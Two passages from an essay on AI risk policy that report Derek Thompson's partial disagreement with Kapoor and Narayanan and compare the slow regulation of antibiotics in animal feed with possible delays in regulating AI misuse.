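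The journalist Derek Thompson, who asks whether AI is a normal technology in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's case for slow economic effects but not their view of the risks. They say he thinks AI's dangers can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Filters that work well against familiar attacks are less reassuring against a new kind that spreads before anyone has learned to recognize it.

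The history of antibiotics is another reason to doubt that good rules will come quickly. Congress responded within a year when a drug poisoned the people who took it. But American regulators did not end the use of important antibiotics to fatten farm animals until 2017, about 66 years after they approved antibiotics in animal feed, perhaps because much of the harm fell on people other than the buyers. AI misuse also often harms people other than the model's buyer, such as those whose hospital or bank is attacked with it.
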